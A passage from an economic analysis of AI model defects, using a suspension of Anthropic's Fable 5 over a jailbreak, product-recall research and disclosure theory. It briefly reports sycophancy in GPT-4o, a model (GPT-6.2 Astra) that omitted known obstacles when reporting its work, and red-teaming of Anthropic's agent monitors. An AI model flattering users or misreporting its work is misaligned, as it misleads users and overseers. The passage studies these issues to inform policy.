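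Others blamed the company. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, as saying that Anthropic had "refused to fix" a jailbreak and that the issue was "easily resolved". Stan (2026), in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*, reported accusations of "recklessness", but also that more than 100 cybersecurity experts wanted the government to reverse its decision. Anthropic's comparison with other models is the best public evidence of how serious the defect was, but Anthropic also has the most to gain from a mild verdict. The government's letter gave no specifics, and officials had at first described their evidence only verbally.

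AI companies and governments have no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily they could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. Until officials accept such a scale, a developer that finds a narrow jailbreak before release can't predict how they will react if it tells them. This uncertainty is a reason to keep quiet about minor defects, though the June order showed that someone else may report them.

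The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic added the classifier to close a gap it considered unimportant. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which makes Fable 5 slightly less useful to programmers than it was in June.

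### What the suspension cost Anthropic

Anthropic's statements on the suspension give no figure for lost sales. The loss was probably much smaller than 19 days of Fable 5 revenue, because customers could switch to the company's other models. New sessions moved to the customer's default model or to Opus 4.8, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). Sessions already running on Fable 5 ended in errors, and software that called the model directly stopped working. FutureSearch gives the price of Fable 5 as $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one), against $25 for Opus, so a customer who moved the same work to Opus still paid Anthropic half as much. Subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until June 22, so Anthropic had little additional revenue from them to lose in the first ten days of the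 suspension.

Anthropic had to make refunds. VTC News reported that customers who had bought or upgraded a plan between June 9 and June 14 could claim back part of the price, though some in the United States said they had received nothing. Customers in the European Union had more success, because EU law lets consumers cancel a digital service within 14 days without giving a reason. Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch* reported that customers had to cancel by June 20 to qualify.

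There is little evidence that customers left. Fortune (2026) reported in the same week that the Department of War had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, but the move followed an earlier dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic's total revenue still rose by nearly half between the second and third quarters. The suspension may have put people off hosted models in general more than Anthropic's in particular. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*, Andrew Bloster of the software security company Black Duck said security leaders were now wary of depending on AI services that can launch "with much fanfare" and then disappear. Customers who share that worry have more reason to consider downloadable models, or suppliers in their own country, than another American company subject to the same government.

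Investors faced a similar uncertainty. After the order, FutureSearch, a forecasting company, kept its median forecast for Anthropic's annualised revenue in May 2027 at $93 billion, but cut its estimate of the chance of a share sale by May 21, 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It also lowered the pessimistic end of its range for Anthropic's market value 90 days after listing from $750 billion to $627 billion, then raised it to about $720 billion after the government lifted the order. These are one forecaster's judgements, not market prices, and the delay it feared did not happen. Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, about four weeks before the forecast's median date.

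Anthropic warned in its S-1, the regulatory filing that contains its prospectus, that similar government actions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm", whatever the outcome, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Securities lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that the damage has been large. But Anthropic has now formally told investors that a government can switch off its best product.

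Besides its promises to the government about early access and jailbreaks, Anthropic began setting up a team to monitor jailbreak reports around the clock. Staffing this team is a continuing cost after release, although the team's work may also make the next model safer.

At least one customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued the federal government in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to strike down the order, saying it had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business (The Next Web, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). Anthropic was not a defendant. The company also said that each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). That is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days, and a plaintiff who wants an urgent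 ruling has every reason to make it.

### Harm that the developer doesn't pay for

Even if Legion exaggerated, it bore an external cost. A prorated refund covers the price of a subscription, but not the work a business loses when its software stops. Companies that had moved their systems to Fable 5 had to move them back at their own expense, and programmers now put up with more false alarms. The pause affected customers in Britain as well as the United States, according to Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI and online safety, and the British customers could do little about an American order.

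A defect that causes serious harm could leave much larger bills unpaid. Anthropic told investors that people might sue it over harm caused by its models and that it might not be able to buy enough insurance. It warned that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any "single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A company can pay out only what it owns and what its insurers cover, and victims bear the rest. The company's losses after release are therefore limited, while the harm from a stolen power-grid password or an engineered pathogen may not be. A developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on preventing defects that could cause such harm.

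For lesser defects, the developer's loss from a retraction can be too large or too small. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon technique, it lost a flagship model for 19 days over a defect that gave attackers nothing new. OpenAI faced only a day's rollback after its model had urged some ordinary people to act on impulse. The developer's loss appears to depend on who finds the defect and who reacts to it at least as much as on how many people it hurts.

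### What recalls cost in other industries

Two cases are too few to establish a typical cost, and Anthropic had no listed shares in June, so investors' reaction can't be measured from its share price. Better numbers exist for older industries, where economists compare the change in a company's share price in the days around a recall with the change in the wider market, and treat the difference as investors' estimate of the total cost.

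This method understates the cost when investors partly expect the recall. Suppose a recall would cost a company *K* and investors put its probability at *p*. The share price already reflects the expected loss *pK*, so when the recall happens, the company's value falls by only (1 − *p*)*K*. A $1 billion recall would reduce the company's value by $980 million if investors had given it a 2% chance, but by only $500 million if they had given it a 50% chance.

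The classic study is Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985). Its conference version examined 32 drug recalls from 1974 to 1982 and 116 recalls by General Motors, Ford and Chrysler from 1967 to 1981. Shareholders lost about 6% of the company's value in a typical drug recall and about 1.5% in a car recall. The drug sample leaned towards the most serious recalls, so 6% is a poor guide to minor ones.

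These losses were much larger than the direct cost of retrieving and replacing the products. When Johnson & Johnson recalled Tylenol capsules in 1982 after poisonings, the recall was expected to cost about $50 million, and new packaging and advertising another $50 million. The company's shares lost over $1 billion in value. Gerard Butters of the Federal Trade Commission, who commented on the paper at the conference, calculated that a major drug recall cost shareholders about $12 for every $1 of direct cost. Competitors also lost around 1% of their value, which would be surprising if customers simply switched brands. Butters suspected that the stock market overreacts, and thought that fear of tighter regulation might explain part of the response. The reaction to the Fable 5 order was somewhat similar, since developers and customers across the industry worried about where the government would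 intervene next.

Later work did not confirm the result for cars. Carmakers announce recalls so often that the effects of one can overlap with those of another. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, reclassified the original data for 1975 to 1981 and kept only recalls that did not overlap with others. According to Stephan (2018), in *The Impact of Automobile Recalls on Stock Prices*, this cut the sample from 63 recalls to 29, and the average loss from 2.48% to 0.31%, too small to distinguish from chance. Rivals showed no significant loss either. Stephan's undergraduate thesis covered 201 recalls of at least 250,000 vehicles between 1980 and 2016 and found no effect on average. He suggested that investors now expect car recalls and have already priced them in, which is what the formula predicts when *p* is high.

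Hoffer and colleagues reexamined only cars, so their work doesn't affect the drug figures. A forced suspension of a flagship AI model looks more like a drug recall because it is rare, conspicuous, and involves a government. Quiet rollbacks of routine updates look more like car recalls. If such rollbacks become common, customers and investors may stop paying attention, and developers will then have less reason to avoid them.

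Even a heavy reputational penalty may not make companies put enough effort into quality. *Product Recalls and Firm Reputation* (Jovanovic, 2020) models buyers who can't see how much effort a company puts into quality. They take a recall as a sign of low effort, so the price they will pay drops, then recovers as time passes without another defect. Jovanovic estimated that reputation made up 8.3% of the value of transport equipment companies between 1978 and 2007. His model assumes that companies lose twelve times their direct costs, a ratio Butters derived from drugs. For cars, Butters put the loss at about $200 per vehicle against direct costs of perhaps $50 to $125, a ratio of 1.6 to 4, so the 8.3% is probably too high. Yet even with the twelvefold penalty, Jovanovic found that companies put too little effort into quality, and he recommended a tax on recalls.

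Butters also pointed out that evidence that recalls are expensive is not evidence that defects are. If regulators ordered recalls arbitrarily, companies would suffer without learning to make better products. Anthropic made roughly this complaint about the June order, which it said did not follow a transparent, fair and technically grounded process. A developer that shares this view will expect a retraction to depend on politics, and will put effort into relations with officials as well as testing.

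### How investors treat companies that come forward

In a study of American consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007, Chen, Ganesan and Liu (2009) found that share prices fell more after proactive recalls, which the company began early and on its own initiative, than after passive ones. They suggested that investors take a prompt response as a sign that the company expects large losses. Among Chinese companies, by contrast, share prices fell more after passive recalls.

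The penalty may also be temporary. The Marketing Science Institute's *Long-term Effects of Product Recalls on Firm Value* analyzed 280 recalls and found that voluntary recalls, along with efforts to put things right afterwards, were best for the company's value in the long run. Both findings can be true if investors are alarmed at first and later learn that the company was being careful.

The manager who decides on a recall may leave before its long-run effects appear. Managers may also suppress voluntary recalls for fear of looking incompetent and damaging their careers, according to a review of recall research by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024). Some managers seem to wait until another company has announced a recall. Ratchet+Wrench's *Study* (2021), a report in a magazine for car repair shops, described research in which 73% of car recalls came in clusters lasting 34 days on average.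 A carmaker that announces a recall soon after others attracts less attention than one that announces first.

For an AI developer, the closest equivalent of a proactive recall is withdrawing a released model before anyone complains. But if the developer tells an auditor about a defect before release, investors and customers hear nothing unless the auditor publishes it or someone leaks it. The developer avoids the immediate penalty that Chen et al. measured, but it also doesn't gain the reputation for candour that might benefit it later. If it expects the finding to become public anyway, the short-term penalty matters again, especially in the months before a share sale, when a fall in the company's value reduces the money it can raise.

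## When the cost difference makes looking, fixing and telling worthwhile

A developer with a model nearly ready to sell has to weigh a definite cost now against a larger one that may never arrive. Three quantities are enough to describe the choice. Let *D* be the early cost of a defect, *R* its late cost, and *s* the surfacing probability, the chance that a released defect becomes known and is traced to the developer. The amounts below are in millions of dollars and are illustrative, because no developer has published the figures needed for this calculation, including its own estimate of *s*.

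### Fixing

Suppose the developer's staff have found a defect. Repairing it costs *D* for certain, while shipping it costs *R* with probability *s*, or *sR* on average. A company that minimises its expected costs will repair the defect when *D* < *sR*, or equivalently when *s* > *D*/*R*.

If the early cost *D* is 150 and the late cost *R* is 2,000, early repair saves money only when *s*, the chance that the defect surfaces, is above 150/2,000, or 0.075. A defect with a 5% chance of surfacing has an expected loss of 100, so shipping it is cheaper than repairing it, even though the late cost is about thirteen times the early cost. With a 20% chance, the expected loss is 400 and repair is cheaper by 250. Boehm's old ratio of 100 to 1 would lower the threshold to 0.01, but the developer would still save money by shipping defects with less than a 1% chance of surfacing.

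The real ratio could be much lower than thirteen. Delay could cost Anthropic up to $57 million a day, and at that rate $150 million would cover less than three days. A two-week delay could cost up to $800 million, which would raise the threshold to 0.4. If the retraction is as mild as OpenAI's one-day rollback of GPT-4o, *R* may be smaller than *D*. A developer that considered only its own costs would then release a model even if its defect was certain to surface.

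### Looking

Before testing, the developer doesn't know whether there is a defect to fix. Suppose the chance of a defect is 0.3, *s* is 0.2, and a test costing 5 catches 80% of defects.

| Expected cost | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 0 | 5 |
| Repairing a defect the test catches | 0 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 150 = 36 |
| Late cost of a defect that ships | 0.3 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 120 | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 2,000 = 24 |
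| Total | 120 | 65 |

In the last cell of the late-cost row, the first 0.2 is the chance that the test misses the defect and the second is *s*. The test finds nothing about three times in four, but it still saves 55 on average. It catches a defect with probability 0.24, and each catch replaces an expected loss of 400 with a repair costing 150. The test is therefore worth 60 before its own cost, and the developer should be willing to pay up to 60 for it.

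Looking requires a slightly higher *s* than fixing does, and with these figures the test is worth its cost only when *s* is above about 0.085. If *s* were 0.08, a developer would fix the defect if it happened to find it, but would not search for it. Below 0.075 the test is worth nothing, because the developer would ship regardless of what it found. The developer may even prefer not to know, since a record of a known defect can count against it later.

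### Telling

By the time a developer considers telling an auditor about a defect it has repaired, it has already paid the early cost, *D*, so that cost no longer affects the decision. The remaining consideration is the chance that the repair was incomplete. This can happen even after a company has cancelled a release, as with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which still tended to omit known obstacles when it reported its work.

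Suppose one repair in five fails and *s* stays at 0.2, so a 0.04 chance remains that the defect will surface after the repair. An auditor who knew about the defect could check the repair and might halve that chance, which would reduce the developer's expected cost by 0.02 × 2,000, or 40.

Auditors do find problems that staff have missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about. This was one short project on monitoring systems, so it doesn't show whether an auditor would halve the risk from a repaired model.

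Credibility could add to the benefit of telling. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits help a developer win over hesitant business and government customers, provide evidence it can use in court, and give insurers the data they need to offer cover. In the example, credibility is worth 10. A developer that sells mainly to governments might value it more, and in this example any value above 20 would make telling worthwhile.

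But the developer has to spend staff time on the auditor's questions, and the release may slip while it waits for an answer. The example puts the cost of this delay at 30, including any further repair the auditor recommends. Information may also escape. Charnock and colleagues list developers' fears that assessors will uncover improprieties with legal or reputational consequences, or come across trade secrets by accident. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 4 of 13 companies evaluated risks before release and publicly reported the results at release, and reporting risks publicly could expose a company to more lawsuits. Telling an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement is less risky, but lawyers may still obtain the auditor's files. The example puts the expected cost of leaks and lawsuits at 30 in one case and 10 in the other.

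| Effect of telling the auditor | Leaks and lawsuits cost 30 | Leaks and lawsuits cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower chance that the defect surfaces | +40 | +40 |
| Credibility | +10 | +10 |
| Delay | −30 | −30 |
| Expected leaks and lawsuits | −30 | −10 |
| Net gain to the developer | −10 | +10 |

When a defect costs less to fix before release than after, a developer saves money by finding and fixing it early. Telling an auditor adds to that saving only if the auditor helps find or fix defects, and that help may add little when the developer's own staff are good.

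A bigger late cost doesn't necessarily make telling more attractive. If a leak costs as much as any other way for the defect to surface, an expected leak cost of 30 means that telling adds a 0.015 chance of surfacing. The auditor removes 0.02, so the net reduction is only 0.005, and the developer would only break even if *R* doubled to 4,000. If telling added more risk than the auditor removed, each increase in *R* would make silence more attractive. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a leak about a defect that the developer has already repaired would probably cost less than a retraction.

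The 40 attributed to telling also includes what the auditor would have found unaided. Suppose the auditor is already examining the model and would remove a quarter of the remaining risk on its own. Telling then adds only 20. The delay and most of the credibility come from the audit itself, whether or not the developer tells, so the developer compares 20 with the cost of leaks and lawsuits. The developer loses 10 by telling if that cost is 30, and gains 10 if the cost is 10.

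Developers have the least reason to disclose defects they have decided not to repair. For example, the defect with a 5% chance of surfacing has an expected cost of 100 if shipped and would cost 150 to repair. If telling an auditor raised that chance to 10%, the expected cost of shipping would rise to 200, and repair would become the cheaper option. Disclosure would then have raised the developer's costs by 50. But users would be safer, and an auditor would want to hear about this defect more than about one already repaired.

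Repairs that sometimes fail also slightly weaken the case for the earlier steps. If one in five fails, the threshold for fixing rises from 0.075 to about 0.094, and the expected cost with the test rises from 65 to about 84, still well below 120.

### Releasing first and repairing later

A developer that hosts its own model can also release it on time and repair the defect afterwards. Suppose repairing the defect before release costs 150, of which 20 is for engineers and 130 is for delay, and the 0.2 chance that the defect surfaces is spread evenly over a year. If the developer releases the model at once and installs the repair a month later, it pays 20 for engineers and has an expected loss of about 33. The total is about 53, compared with 150 for holding the model back. Releasing first stays cheaper as long as the repair takes less than about four months.

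However, a defect's chance of surfacing is often highest just after release, when millions of users start trying the model on the same day. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy within three days of starting its release, and the US government acted against Fable 5 three days after launch. If half of the chance of surfacing falls in the first month, releasing first costs 20 plus 200, and the developer does better to hold the model back. Repairing later is therefore most attractive for defects that take users a long time to notice.

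Developers who publish a model's weights can reliably repair defects only before release, which ought to make them more careful.

Publishing the weights also raises or lowers *s*, depending on the defect. Outside researchers can inspect the model closely, so they are more likely to notice a flaw in the model itself, and they know who made it. Misuse is harder to trace. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developer can't see how people use the model or connect a particular abuse with its source. Even ordinary fine-tuning, where a customer trains the model further for its own purposes, can weaken the safeguards, and the original developer can reasonably blame the customer. People have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model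 Risk Management* (2026).

If all this cuts *s* from 0.2 to 0.05 for a weak safeguard, the expected loss falls from 400 to 100 and the developer releases a defect it can never recall. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the Chinese developer Z.AI, conclude that developers should set stricter triggers for open-weight models in pre-release tests for dangerous capabilities.

### Slow harms and short horizons

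According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), private companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. In the three-step model, delay weakens the incentive to repair less than difficulty in tracing does. If the developer discounts future losses by 10% a year, a late cost of 2,000 five years from now is worth about 1,240 today. The threshold for *s* rises from 0.075 to 0.12, so a defect with a 20% chance of surfacing is still worth repairing. If the harm is spread thinly over many people who can't prove what caused it, *s* may fall close to zero, and then no plausible *R* will make repair worthwhile.

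As with product recalls, the manager who decides may leave before the late cost is due. If a manager counts only first-year losses, and a third of the 0.2 chance falls in that year, the effective *s* is 0.067. That is just below the threshold, so the manager ships a defect that the company should have repaired. A planned share sale can have the same effect on a whole board.

Managers with shorter horizons also have less reason to tell the auditor, because the delay comes before release and most of the 40 the auditor saves comes later. A manager who counted only a third of that 40, or about 13, would need very large gains from credibility to justify telling.

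### Harm to other people

The developer's calculation leaves out losses to outsiders. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) formally models companies that deploy AI systems which attackers may breach, with outsiders losing *e* dollars for each dollar the company loses. The company would make the best choice for society if it weighed its own losses 1 + *e* times as heavily. If outsiders lose as much as the developer does (*e* = 1), the threshold halves from 0.075 to 0.0375.

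Tying outside harm to the developer's own loss understates the problem for defects that stay hidden, because victims suffer whether or not anyone traces the harm. Let *h* be the chance that the defect does harm and *X* the amount that outsiders lose if it does. Society gains from a repair when *D* < *sR* + *hX*. With *s* at 0.05, *h* at 0.1 and *X* at 1,000, the two terms on the right come to 100 each. Their sum exceeds the *D* of 150, so the repair would benefit society, although the developer would ship without it. This calculation should leave out some of *R*, because a customer who moves to a rival is a loss to one company and a gain to another.

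The same applies to telling the auditor about a defect. Suppose disclosure loses the developer 10 but lets the auditor cut the chance of a 1,000 loss to outsiders by 0.02. That reduction is worth 20, so disclosure would leave society 10 better off, but the developer still keeps quiet.

Competition between developers worsens the problem by raising *D*. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three laboratories racing for a commercial prize. Each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but bears only part of the added risk of catastrophe. In the model, they make as much progress in 18 months as they would in 69 months under a common rule. Gan set the strength of the contest to produce that speed, so the result shows how much the prize would have to matter to explain such a race, not how much it actually matters.

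Gan also examines the White House Accord. In Gan's model, the accord's audits can reduce risk if they lead to more safety work, but they don't slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much from speeding up. Requiring every laboratory to use 25% of its computing power for safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while having the laboratories coordinate their speed cuts it to 4.1%. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison between policies is more informative than the percentages. For the three-step model, Gan's results suggest that hiring auditors won't change the cost of delay much.

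### What published models leave out

The three-step model assumes that the developer bears *R*, but often a business that has built the developer's model into its own product bears it first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies that case with one provider and several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The provider decides how much safety training to do, and the firms bargain with it over fees. Each firm can then add its own safety training before they compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, cost only the firms money. The provider still has a reason to make its model safer, because the firms will pay more for a safer model.

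In Tsoy's model, the provider may invest too little in safety because bargaining leaves it with only part of a safer model's value to the firms. The firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains at its competitors' expense by having fewer accidents. Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider has no effect on safety, because the provider raises its fees. New liability makes accidents more expensive, which encourages safety training, but it also reduces everyone's profits and therefore how much they have reason to invest.

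These results apply to everyday errors that more training data steadily reduces. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that AI doesn't let one firm drive out the rest. Tsoy models audits as a minimum level of safety that a regulator enforces perfectly at a fixed cost. This minimum never lowers the provider's investment, but one that is too strict can push the provider out of the market. Since every accident costs the firms money and everyone knows how safe the model is, *s* is in effect 1. The provider never discovers anything that others don't know, so it never has to decide whether to disclose it.

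In the three-step model, delay is only a cost, but it can also have benefits. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a laboratory with a new AI system that is good at hacking. The laboratory can release the system to everyone, give defenders early access or withhold it from everyone. Defenders and attackers then race over the same software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, whereas attackers need only find the flaw and build an exploit.

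Because the defenders' path is longer, giving both sides a better model doesn't help the defenders much. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, simulated attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defenders' losses barely changed. When the laboratory gave defenders Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, attacks fell back to 0.27. Giving defenders some head start was the laboratory's best choice in 80% to 95% of simulated runs, depending on the pair of models.

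The direction of this result is more reliable than the 24-week figure. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what delay costs a laboratory, so they tried a range of values and picked one at which the choice wasn't trivial. Their estimates of each AI model's hacking skill came from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. With one software flaw instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks. The modelled laboratory also counts the defenders' full losses as its own. Landolt and colleagues accept that a laboratory weighing its private cost of delay may choose a shorter period than society would want.

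Their game bears on the cost of telling, although it has no auditor, hidden defect or retraction. An auditor can work during a head start that the developer would have given defenders anyway, so the audit causes no further delay. Removing the 30 for delay from the example turns a loss of 10 into a gain of 20, even with the higher figure for leaks and lawsuits. This works only for models whose release the developer already wants to stagger, mostly those with strong cyber capabilities.

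Neither model includes the chance that a defect stays hidden. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) comes closer. In its model, a vendor decides how open its product will be to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. The vendor risks a penalty only when harm occurs and there is evidence of it, and openness makes evidence more likely. Customers insist on a minimum level of openness, and the vendor provides no more than that, because more would cost money and raise the expected penalty. It then reduces harm only as far as the expected penalty justifies.

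In their worked example, the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. It falls to 0.37 when customers find it hard to switch suppliers and there is no independent auditor, and to 0.27 when switching is easier. If there is also a strong independent audit, the vendor removes the harm completely. The numbers are illustrative, and the audit in that last case is more than twice as strong as it needs to be. But the reasoning matches the three-step model, in which a developer with a low *s* has little reason to repair defects and a good reason not to raise *s* by disclosing them.

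Audits work in this model because the vendor can't refuse them. Burnat and Davidson treat the strength of auditing as set by the surrounding institutions, and warn that auditors who are captured by the vendor or do only superficial checks add little. They also assume that everyone knows how risky the product is. But a developer that hires its own auditor usually knows more about a defect than the auditor does, and can choose how much to share.

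## Why silence can pay, according to the economics of disclosure

A developer has even more control over what its customers learn than over what its auditor learns, so it could announce good test results and keep bad ones to itself. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that this strategy can fail. If buyers know that a seller is withholding information, they assume the worst, so every seller except the worst does better by disclosing. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI models, developers would disclose defects without any law, even if retractions did them little harm. Much of the later research tries to explain why real sellers so often stay silent.

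### How silence unravels

Suppose four developers sell models that differ only in safety. Buyers who knew how safe each model was would pay $100 a month for the safest, $80 for the next, then $60 and $40. If nobody discloses, buyers can't tell the models apart and pay the average, $70. The developers of the $100 and $80 models could charge more if buyers knew how safe their models were, so they publish their test results. Buyers now know that any developer still silent has a $60 or a $40 model, and they offer $50. The developer of the $60 model then publishes too, and the last developer gets $40 whether it discloses or not.

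Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the argument holds with only one seller. In his example, a monopolist sells closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and can be vague about the number inside but can't lie. If the monopolist promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. They assume that a box with no label is empty. The monopolist expects this reasoning and so prints the true number.

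The argument rests on four assumptions:

- The seller knows the quality of its product, and buyers know that it knows.
- Whatever the seller says is true, because buyers can check it cheaply afterwards.
- Disclosure costs the seller nothing.
- Buyers notice what the seller has left out and assume the worst about it.

Grossman distinguished claims that buyers can check from claims they can't. A buyer can check a diamond seller's claim about a stone's weight, but a patient can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A developer's claim that its model is safe is like the doctor's. The developer can make a checkable claim about what share of a published set of harmful requests its filter blocks, but it can't easily prove that the model has no serious defect.

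When quality is too hard to describe or check, Grossman suggested that sellers offer a warranty against something buyers can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers would then suspect any seller that offered less than a full warranty. An AI developer could in principle promise to pay for any harm its model causes. But insurance may not cover the gravest harms, so promising to pay for those would be rash.

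### When buyers can't tell whether the seller has tested

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that unravelling stops early if some sellers have nothing to disclose. Suppose four more developers sell models they have never tested, worth $70 on average. Buyers can't distinguish a developer that hasn't tested from one that is hiding a bad result. The developers of the $100 and $80 models still publish. The silent group contains the four untested models and the $60 and $40 ones, with an average value of about $63. The developer of the $60 model would lose about $3 by publishing, so it keeps quiet. The developer of the $40 model gets about $23 a month more than buyers would pay if they knew its value.

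If even one developer has not tested its model, the worst of the four can still benefit from staying silent. The developer of the $60 model would publish, but the two that stayed silent would sell their models for $55 each.

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, describe how sellers with bad news benefit from being mistaken for sellers with no news. The untested sellers lose money as a result, because they get $63 for models worth $70. They would like to prove that they know nothing, perhaps by hiring an auditor to certify it. Polinsky and Shavell assume that this is impossible because a private auditor can't discover what a company knows. A government has a better chance because it can compel testimony under oath.

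Whether an AI developer can gain from silence depends on the defect. The largest companies report tests for biological and cyber dangers in their system cards, so customers would have good reason to be suspicious of a card that left them out. But few customers know whether a developer has tested for a particular kind of false reporting or emotional manipulation. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had no test for sycophancy, but outsiders could not tell whether it had no test or was hiding the results.

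### When disclosure has a price

Robert Verrecchia added the cost of disclosure in 1983. Suppose that publishing results costs each of the original four developers $15 a month per customer, perhaps because competitors learn from them. The developer of the $100 model publishes and keeps $85. The developer of the $80 model would keep only $65, less than the $70 average for all four, so it waits. Once the $100 model leaves the silent group, the average falls to $60, and the developer of the $80 model publishes too. The average then falls to $50. The developer of the $60 model would keep only $45, so it stays silent, and no one else publishes.

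Silence also becomes harder to interpret. Gilson's *Value Creation by Business Lawyers* calls it a "noisy" signal, because the seller may be hiding bad news or only protecting a valuable secret.

AI vendors do worry about these costs. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that American state and local governments ask AI vendors to complete. The GovAI Coalition, a group of governments, designed the form and keeps a public registry of the answers. Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and two reviewers scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale.

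Vendors were fairly good at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. But 21 forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score. One vendor said it had used "tens of thousands of images" but didn't describe them. Another answered the question about performance with the time its product saved on writing reports, which is useful to a buyer but doesn't measure errors.

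Vendors gave two main explanations in the interviews. One was that much of what they write to a government can become public under records laws, so competitors could read it. One vendor regarded its methods as its "edge". The other was that some vendors had built their product on another company's model and couldn't answer some questions because they didn't know how that company had trained it. Dye's problem therefore arises in an ordinary purchase, because an official reading a blank answer can't tell whether the vendor is hiding something or doesn't know.

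The vendors in the study had at most 200 employees. A company that trains its own frontier model can't claim ignorance of its training data, but it has more valuable secrets to protect than those vendors do. The study also doesn't show which silent vendors had poor results, so it doesn't establish how much of the silence was concealment.

### When buyers aren't suspicious enough

Unravelling also fails if buyers think too well of silent sellers. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* with a two-player laboratory game. The sender has private information and can reveal it or keep quiet, and the receiver judges what it is. The sender benefits when that judgement is favourable, and the receiver when it is accurate.

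In a disclosure experiment, senders shared favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Receivers should have assumed the worst when a sender kept quiet, since a sender with good news would have shared it, but many weren't sceptical enough. Senders, on average, correctly anticipated this, so it made sense for them to withhold bad news. Receivers were too trusting when they didn't get repeated feedback about what the silence had concealed. Customers of AI companies rarely get that feedback, because most never find out what a system card left out.

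How a developer presents its omissions may matter too. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a later experiment based on this game. Its premise is that people may interpret silence better when they can see a sender's choices about several attributes at once. If that is right, a blank would be more conspicuous on a standard system card with a heading for every known type of defect than on a card whose headings the developer chose.

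The same pattern appears outside the laboratory. Producers of healthy food tend to print nutrition labels voluntarily, while producers of unhealthy food often don't, according to research reviewed in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier paper (2005), Ginger Zhe Jin, who co-wrote the laboratory study, found incomplete disclosure among American health plans.

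Erlei and colleagues also ran an experiment on buyers of AI. They recruited 330 people online and asked each to make 30 judgements about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. Participants could make each judgement themselves or pass it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Each group faced three, six or nine bad systems. Some groups got no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy rating, which was high for every good system and a third of the bad ones. One group, which faced nine bad systems, got full information about all ten.

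When nine out of ten systems were bad, a system picked at random would be right about 22% of the time, while the researchers assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Participants who saw no information about the systems, or only the accuracy rating, still passed about a third of their decisions to an AI. Those who saw no information underestimated the number of bad systems when bad systems were common and overestimated it when they were rare, and 30 rounds of practice barely corrected them. Unravelling requires sellers that disclose nothing to lose their customers, but in this experiment they kept many of them.

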